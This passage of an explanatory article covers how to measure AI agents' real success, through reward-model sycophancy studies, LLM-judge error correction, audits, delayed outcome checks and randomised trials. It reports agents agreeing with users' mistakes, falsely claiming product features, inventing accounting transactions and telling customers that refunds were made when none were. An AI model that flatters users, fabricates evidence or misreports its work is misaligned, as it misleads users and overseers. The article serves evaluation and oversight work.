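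Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When the transcript showed that the harm had happened, ratings were well below average if people had gone against their own values by acting on the AI's words or moral judgements, often with signs of regret. Ratings were still above average if people had adopted a false belief, probably because they didn't know it was false.

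Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. The researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different answer, so the study doesn't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how such preferences affect a trained model. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices so that it can predict which answer they would prefer. The researchers tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they compared 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake with 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average.

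They then had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Suppose one response in five agrees with the user's mistake and the reward model always scores agreement higher. The chance of keeping an agreeing response is 20% with one response but 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, with eight. In the experiment, agreement also rose with the number of responses on questions where agreeing earned a higher reward. It fell on the other questions, so stronger selection helps when the right answer earns the higher reward. If an agent learned from ratings like those of the GAUGE panel, which had no positive link with success, training would not systematically reward it for finishing tasks.

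### What can limit the damage

One reply to these results is that user ratings contain information no checker has. A program can confirm that a refund exists, but it can't detect that the agent's explanation confused the customer. User reactions also cover far more situations than any test set. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a code-suggestion model using data on which suggestions developers accept. The system handles over 400 million requests a day.

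Cursor also reports benefits from training Composer on users' live reactions. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The evidence that reactions are useful is only modest, because these measures probably resemble the ones Cursor rewarded in training, and Cursor's post gives no margins of error.

Low ratings may be more useful than high ones because, according to OpenAI, a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Something had gone wrong in the failed bookings too, but there the agent was penalized for honestly reporting the error. A low rating is therefore a good reason to inspect a run, but it can be a poor reward on its own.

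Companies can also combine several signals. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of K independent checks catches a false claim:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

where each s is one check's chance of catching it. If three checks each catch half of all false claims, only 12.5% get past all three. The paper proves that gaming shrinks at this rate if the penalty for a detected false claim at least cancels the gain.

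Independent signals are hard to find in practice. In the double-charge case, the customer's survey, the closed chat and a model's reading of the transcript all depend on the agent's message, so one false sentence can make all three wrong. It would not affect a check of the payment system. Adding a signal can also make results worse. OpenAI believes this happened when its changes weakened the main reward.

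The evidence for broader rewards is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to invite answers that weaken the user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't substantially change the share of such answers. The reward model therefore didn't favour them as strongly as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

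Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested whether the model keeps the other benefits of human feedback. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

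A target tied to the outcome has more direct experimental support. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given once the buyer knew more about how the purchase had turned out. A language model played the buyers during training. The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

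| Average result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the requirement counted as −1, and buying nothing counted as 0. On average, people using the first assistant would therefore have done better to buy nothing, yet they rated it as highly as the second. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. The participants weren't spending their own money, and the assistants were small models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a real shop. The experiment tested delayed ratings and did not test a program that checks a database.

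*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to graders. It argues that a rubric built from runs with known outcomes is less likely to end up rewarding fluent writing.

Verified outcomes can still fail as targets if the agent controls the evidence, as when models in AccountingBench invented transactions. A refund agent can't cheat this way if the payment provider keeps the record. But if its target is the share of requests that end in a refund, it can reach 100% by refunding everyone who asks, so the target also has to track refunds the shop didn't owe.

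## Estimating real success when there is no answer key

A benchmark's designers decide what the right result is before the agent starts, but usually nobody has done this for a live request. When a customer writes "You charged me twice", the second payment may be a mistake, a separate order or a temporary hold. Someone has to check the account to find out, which is most of the work of handling the request. Working out the right answer to every request would therefore cost almost as much as having staff do the job.

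Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed start with a set of questions and expert answers, then add real requests as experts review them. This set measures how well the agent handles past requests, but not how many of this week's customers got their money back. To estimate that number, a company can have a model judge the transcripts, audit a sample, check its records later, or randomly assign some customers to an alternative.

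### A model's judgement of the transcript

The cheapest method is to give a language model the transcript of each run and ask it whether the agent did what the user wanted. The estimated success rate is the share of runs that the model marks as successful.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), part of a series on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, defines task success as Claude's own assessment of whether Claude completed the task. Claude gives a yes-or-no answer for each transcript. The researchers found that a simple version of this classifier matched human ratings better than a more complex one.

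They applied it to about a million conversations in the Claude.ai app and a million records from the API, all from one week in November 2025. Businesses use the API to build Claude into their own software.

| Transcripts | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai, all conversations | 67% |
| Claude.ai, software development | 61% |
| Claude.ai, managing personal life | 78% |
| API, all records | 49% |

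To validate the Claude.ai measure, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations. Privacy rules limited them to conversations on which users had sent feedback. For the API measure, they used internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set is fully representative and call their measures "directionally accurate" rather than exact.

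The 67% figure is therefore rough. The difference between 61% and 78% is probably more reliable, but only if Claude judges both kinds of task equally well. Claude may recognise failed code more easily than bad personal advice, because programmers often paste in the error message.

Appel and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth helps Claude.ai users correct mistakes, but part of the gap between the app and the API may also come from the data. Each API record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so the judge can't assess whether a later response completed the task.

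Users choose which tasks to bring, as OpenAI's own researchers do. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more. If users avoid tasks they expect to fail, success would fall more steeply for tasks chosen at random.

For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. Claude judged the experienced users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and 4 points after the researchers also adjusted for the model, type of use and country. Experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it. Experienced users may also write in ways that make success easier to recognise from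 a transcript.

Transcripts may become harder to judge as agents work more independently. Anthropic (2026, June edition) reports that the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 exchanges, while the median session that produces a blog post with its coding agent, Claude Code, has a single human prompt. A judge reading such a Claude Code transcript has almost no user reactions to go on.

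The verdict also depends on the question given to the judge. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, offers a "completeness" judge that fails a conversation if the agent resets a password but doesn't update the billing address the user also wanted to change. It can still pass a factually wrong answer, because it doesn't assess correctness.

Showing the judge the agent's tool calls helps. In the double-charge chat, for example, the log contains no refund call. Even so, of the conversations that the policy-aware judge in GAUGE accepted, a fifth had failed.

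### Correcting the model's rate with an audit

A company can correct for the judge's mistakes if it knows how often the judge makes them. It takes a random sample of runs, has people establish what really happened in each, and calculates two rates:

- The **true-pass rate**, *t*, is the share of real successes that the judge passes.
- The **false-pass rate**, *f*, is the share of real failures that the judge passes.

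If *s* is the true success rate, the judge's observed pass rate is

observed rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

Solving for *s* gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of real successes, 30% of real failures, and 80% of all runs. The true success rate is then (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The paper also shows that the raw rate can be wrong in either direction. With this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is about 86%. The raw rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

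The audit has to use better evidence than the judge had. If the auditors read only the transcript, they will miss the same failures as the judge, and the judge will look accurate. They should check the payment system, and they shouldn't see the judge's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which would have biased the labellers towards agreeing with it.

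#### How the audit's uncertainty carries over

Suppose the shop has the judge read 10,000 conversations and audits 260 of them:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem really solved | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Problem not solved | 18 | 42 | 60 |

These counts give the same 95% and 30%. But the 30% comes from only 60 conversations, so it could easily be several points too high or too low. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

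variance ≈ [p(1 − p) ÷ n + s² × t(1 − t) ÷ m₁ + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀] ÷ (t − f)²

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of conversations judged, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of audited successes and failures. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or 5.6 points in this example. Having the judge read a million conversations instead of 10,000 would barely reduce the margin, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the audit.

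There are other ways to use the same data. The shop could ignore the judge and report that 200 of the 260 audited conversations succeeded. It could also start from that audited rate and use the judge to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

adjusted rate = audited success rate + λ × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the audit)

This method is called PPI++. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts match the real results, and is about 0.7 here.

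| Estimate | Success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 80% | ±0.8 points, ignoring the judge's mistakes |
| Audit alone | 77% | ±5.1 points |
| Correction formula | 77% | ±5.6 points |
| Audit adjusted with PPI++ | 77% | ±3.8 points |

The correction formula does slightly worse than the audit alone, even though it uses 10,000 more verdicts. Lee and colleagues found a similar result with real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected rate to be more precise than human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

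The formula is more useful if the shop wants to reuse the audit in later months. Suppose the agent's true success rate falls to 60% the next month, but the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passes 69% of conversations, and the formula correctly gives (0.69 − 0.30) ÷ 0.65, or 60%. Last month's audit alone would still give 77%, and adding the PPI++ adjustment would give about 69%.

Very small audits can make the formula useless. With only three audited failures, the shop's estimate would be 84% if the judge had passed none of them, 76% if it had passed one, 47% if it had passed two and 400% if it had passed all three. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

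A company can also calculate the uncertainty by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, redraws its data and audit results at random 10,000 times, applies the formula each time and uses the spread of the answers as the confidence interval.

#### When an old audit misleads

The formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same as in the audit. Suppose the shop introduces a new agent whose closing messages are more confident, so the judge now passes 50% of its failures instead of 30%. The new agent solves 70% of problems, but the judge passes 81.5% of its conversations. With the old error rates, the formula gives 79%. The shop would conclude that success had risen from 77% to 79%, when it had fallen by seven points.

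This can happen even when customers ask the same things. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a new agent may write in a different style or at greater length, and the judge may be biased towards that style. It recommends testing whether the old calibration predicts the right average for the new agent. If it doesn't, the company should recalibrate or avoid stating a success rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Two judges assessed the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

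| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, judge 1 | Gemma's estimated lead, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Formula, one audit shared by both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Formula, separate audit for each model | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate audit for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

With a shared audit, the correction increased the error, and the confidence intervals wrongly excluded a lead for Gemma. Using separate audits removed this false confidence, but the formula's intervals widened to roughly 100 points. With PPI++, the right model came out ahead, but its estimated lead was much too large.

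The judges barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between the true-pass and false-pass rates, *t* − *f*, was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. The formula divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any error.

Fiedler recommends reporting *t* − *f* for each model, with its confidence interval. A large difference between models is a warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee a good result. In mathematics, the judges' error rates looked similar enough for both models, yet the shared audit still showed Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were almost equal.

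These results come from exam questions and small models, so the errors could be smaller or larger in customer service. Still, a company shouldn't use one agent's audit to compare that agent with another. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend a new audit when the judge, the simulated user or the set of agents changes, or when the agents being compared perform similarly. Adding judges may not help. In their test, averaging four judges led to the same number of wrong choices between similar agents as using the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

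### Checking what happened later

A delayed check looks for evidence outside the conversation. It needs a record of each request and access to the systems where success or failure would appear.

| What to check | Evidence of success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The payment provider shows the right amount, paid once | Whether the shop owed the money |
| Recontact | The customer doesn't return about the same problem through any channel | Customers who gave up |
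| Ticket | Nobody reopens it | Customers who open a new ticket instead |
| Code change | Developers don't revert it | Faults that nobody has noticed, as with code survival |

This method labels each run a success or failure only after a waiting period, so runs still in that period don't belong in the success rate yet.

#### Choosing the waiting period

The wait should be long enough for whoever would report a failure to notice it. If refunds take up to five days to post, the shop can check the payment provider's records after ten days. A customer who trusts the agent may not notice a missing refund until the next monthly statement, so a recontact check needs about 35 days to catch this customer, much longer than the 72 hours Zendesk waits.

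Longer waits also include more people who come back about something else. A shop can see the trade-off by following a group of older conversations for 90 days. These are hypothetical results for 1,000 conversations:

| Days since the conversation | Returned about the same problem | Returned about something else |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 3 |
| 7 | 90 | 7 |
| 35 | 135 | 35 |
| 90 | 150 | 90 |

A 35-day wait catches 90% of the related returns that appear within 90 days. Waiting the full 90 days adds 15 related returns but 55 unrelated ones, so it makes sense only if the shop can separate the two reliably.

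A shop can't safely count repeat contacts over a short period and multiply by a fixed factor to estimate the count over a longer one. In the T-Tech experiment by Stoianov and colleagues, 80% of the old bot's five-day repeat contacts came within 48 hours, compared with 73% of the new agent's. A factor based on the old bot would have underestimated the new agent's five-day repeat contacts and made it look better than it was.

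#### Matching contacts across channels

To find a customer who chats on Monday and phones on Friday, the shop has to connect two records:

1. It links records that share an account, email address, phone number or order number.
2. It looks for later contacts from the same customer within the waiting period.
3. It decides whether they concern the same problem. Two contacts about the same payment almost certainly do. A person or a model can read the unclear cases.

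The system will miss some matches, for example when a customer chats without logging in and then calls from a work phone. The shop can estimate how many by having staff ask a random sample of callers whether they have already contacted the shop about the problem. If the system had linked only 80% of those who say yes to their earlier contact, a measured recontact rate of 12% would mean a true rate of about 15%. False matches, as when two people share an account, make the measured rate too high.

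### Randomised comparison

A success rate doesn't show what the agent changed. If 90% of customers get their refund, the agent may have improved the service or made it worse, depending on how many would have got it otherwise. The best way to find out is to assign customers at random to the agent or to an alternative, such as staff or an older agent, and measure the same outcome in both groups:

effect of the agent = success rate with the agent − success rate with the alternative

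The shop should randomise customers instead of conversations. Otherwise a customer the agent couldn't help might get help from staff on the second attempt, and the shop couldn't tell which group the outcome belonged to. It should also keep every customer in their original group, even if the agent hands the conversation to staff. Removing those customers would leave the agent with the easier cases.

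Randomisation also makes recontact easier to interpret. Unrelated returns should be about equally common in both groups, so they cancel out when the shop subtracts one rate from the other. Missed matches make the difference look smaller but don't normally reverse it, as long as the system misses the same share in each group.

In the T-Tech experiment, the new agent's five-day repeat contact rate was 2.9 points lower than the old bot's, although the rate itself, 39.8%, looks bad in isolation. If the conversations are independent, the margin of error is about one point, so the new agent prevented roughly 19 to 39 repeat contacts per 1,000 conversations.

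That result compares the new agent with an old bot, so it doesn't show how well either does against staff. Repeat contact is also an imperfect measure of success, because customers who like an agent may come back with more questions.

Randomised comparisons need many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in successful refunds from 95% to 92%, the shop would need about 1,050 customers in each group. The groups can also affect each other. If the agent takes half the conversations, staff have more time for the rest, so they may do better than if they handled everything.

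### Figures to report together

Suppose the shop assigns 2,000 customers whom it has charged twice to its agent or its staff at random. It also assigns 400 customers who ask for a refund they aren't owed. These hypothetical results are the minimum it should report:

| Figure | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Customers charged twice, with nobody excluded | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct refund posted within ten days | 900 (90%) | 940 (94%) |
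| Refunded without help from staff | 780 (78%) | Not applicable |
| Told that the refund was made, but none posted | 60 (6%) | 10 (1%) |
| Returned about the same problem within 35 days, through any channel | 170 (17%) | 130 (13%) |
| Refunds paid to the 200 customers per group who weren't owed one | 6 (3%) | 4 (2%) |
| Satisfied customers among those who answered the survey | 68 of 80 (85%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

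The agent closed 860 of its 1,000 conversations with the double-charged customers without a human, but four percentage points fewer of its customers got their refund, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. A dashboard with only the 86% closure rate and the 85% satisfaction score would miss this and make the agent look successful. The customer who gave five stars for a refund that never came is one of the 60 in the fourth row. The shop can use the list of those 60 customers to refund them before they notice.

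For requests that leave no record to check, such as questions about how to use a product, the shop should report the judge's raw pass rate, the corrected rate with its margin of error, both of the judge's error rates, and the size and date of the audit. It should also state which agent the audit covered, so nobody applies the correction to a different one.
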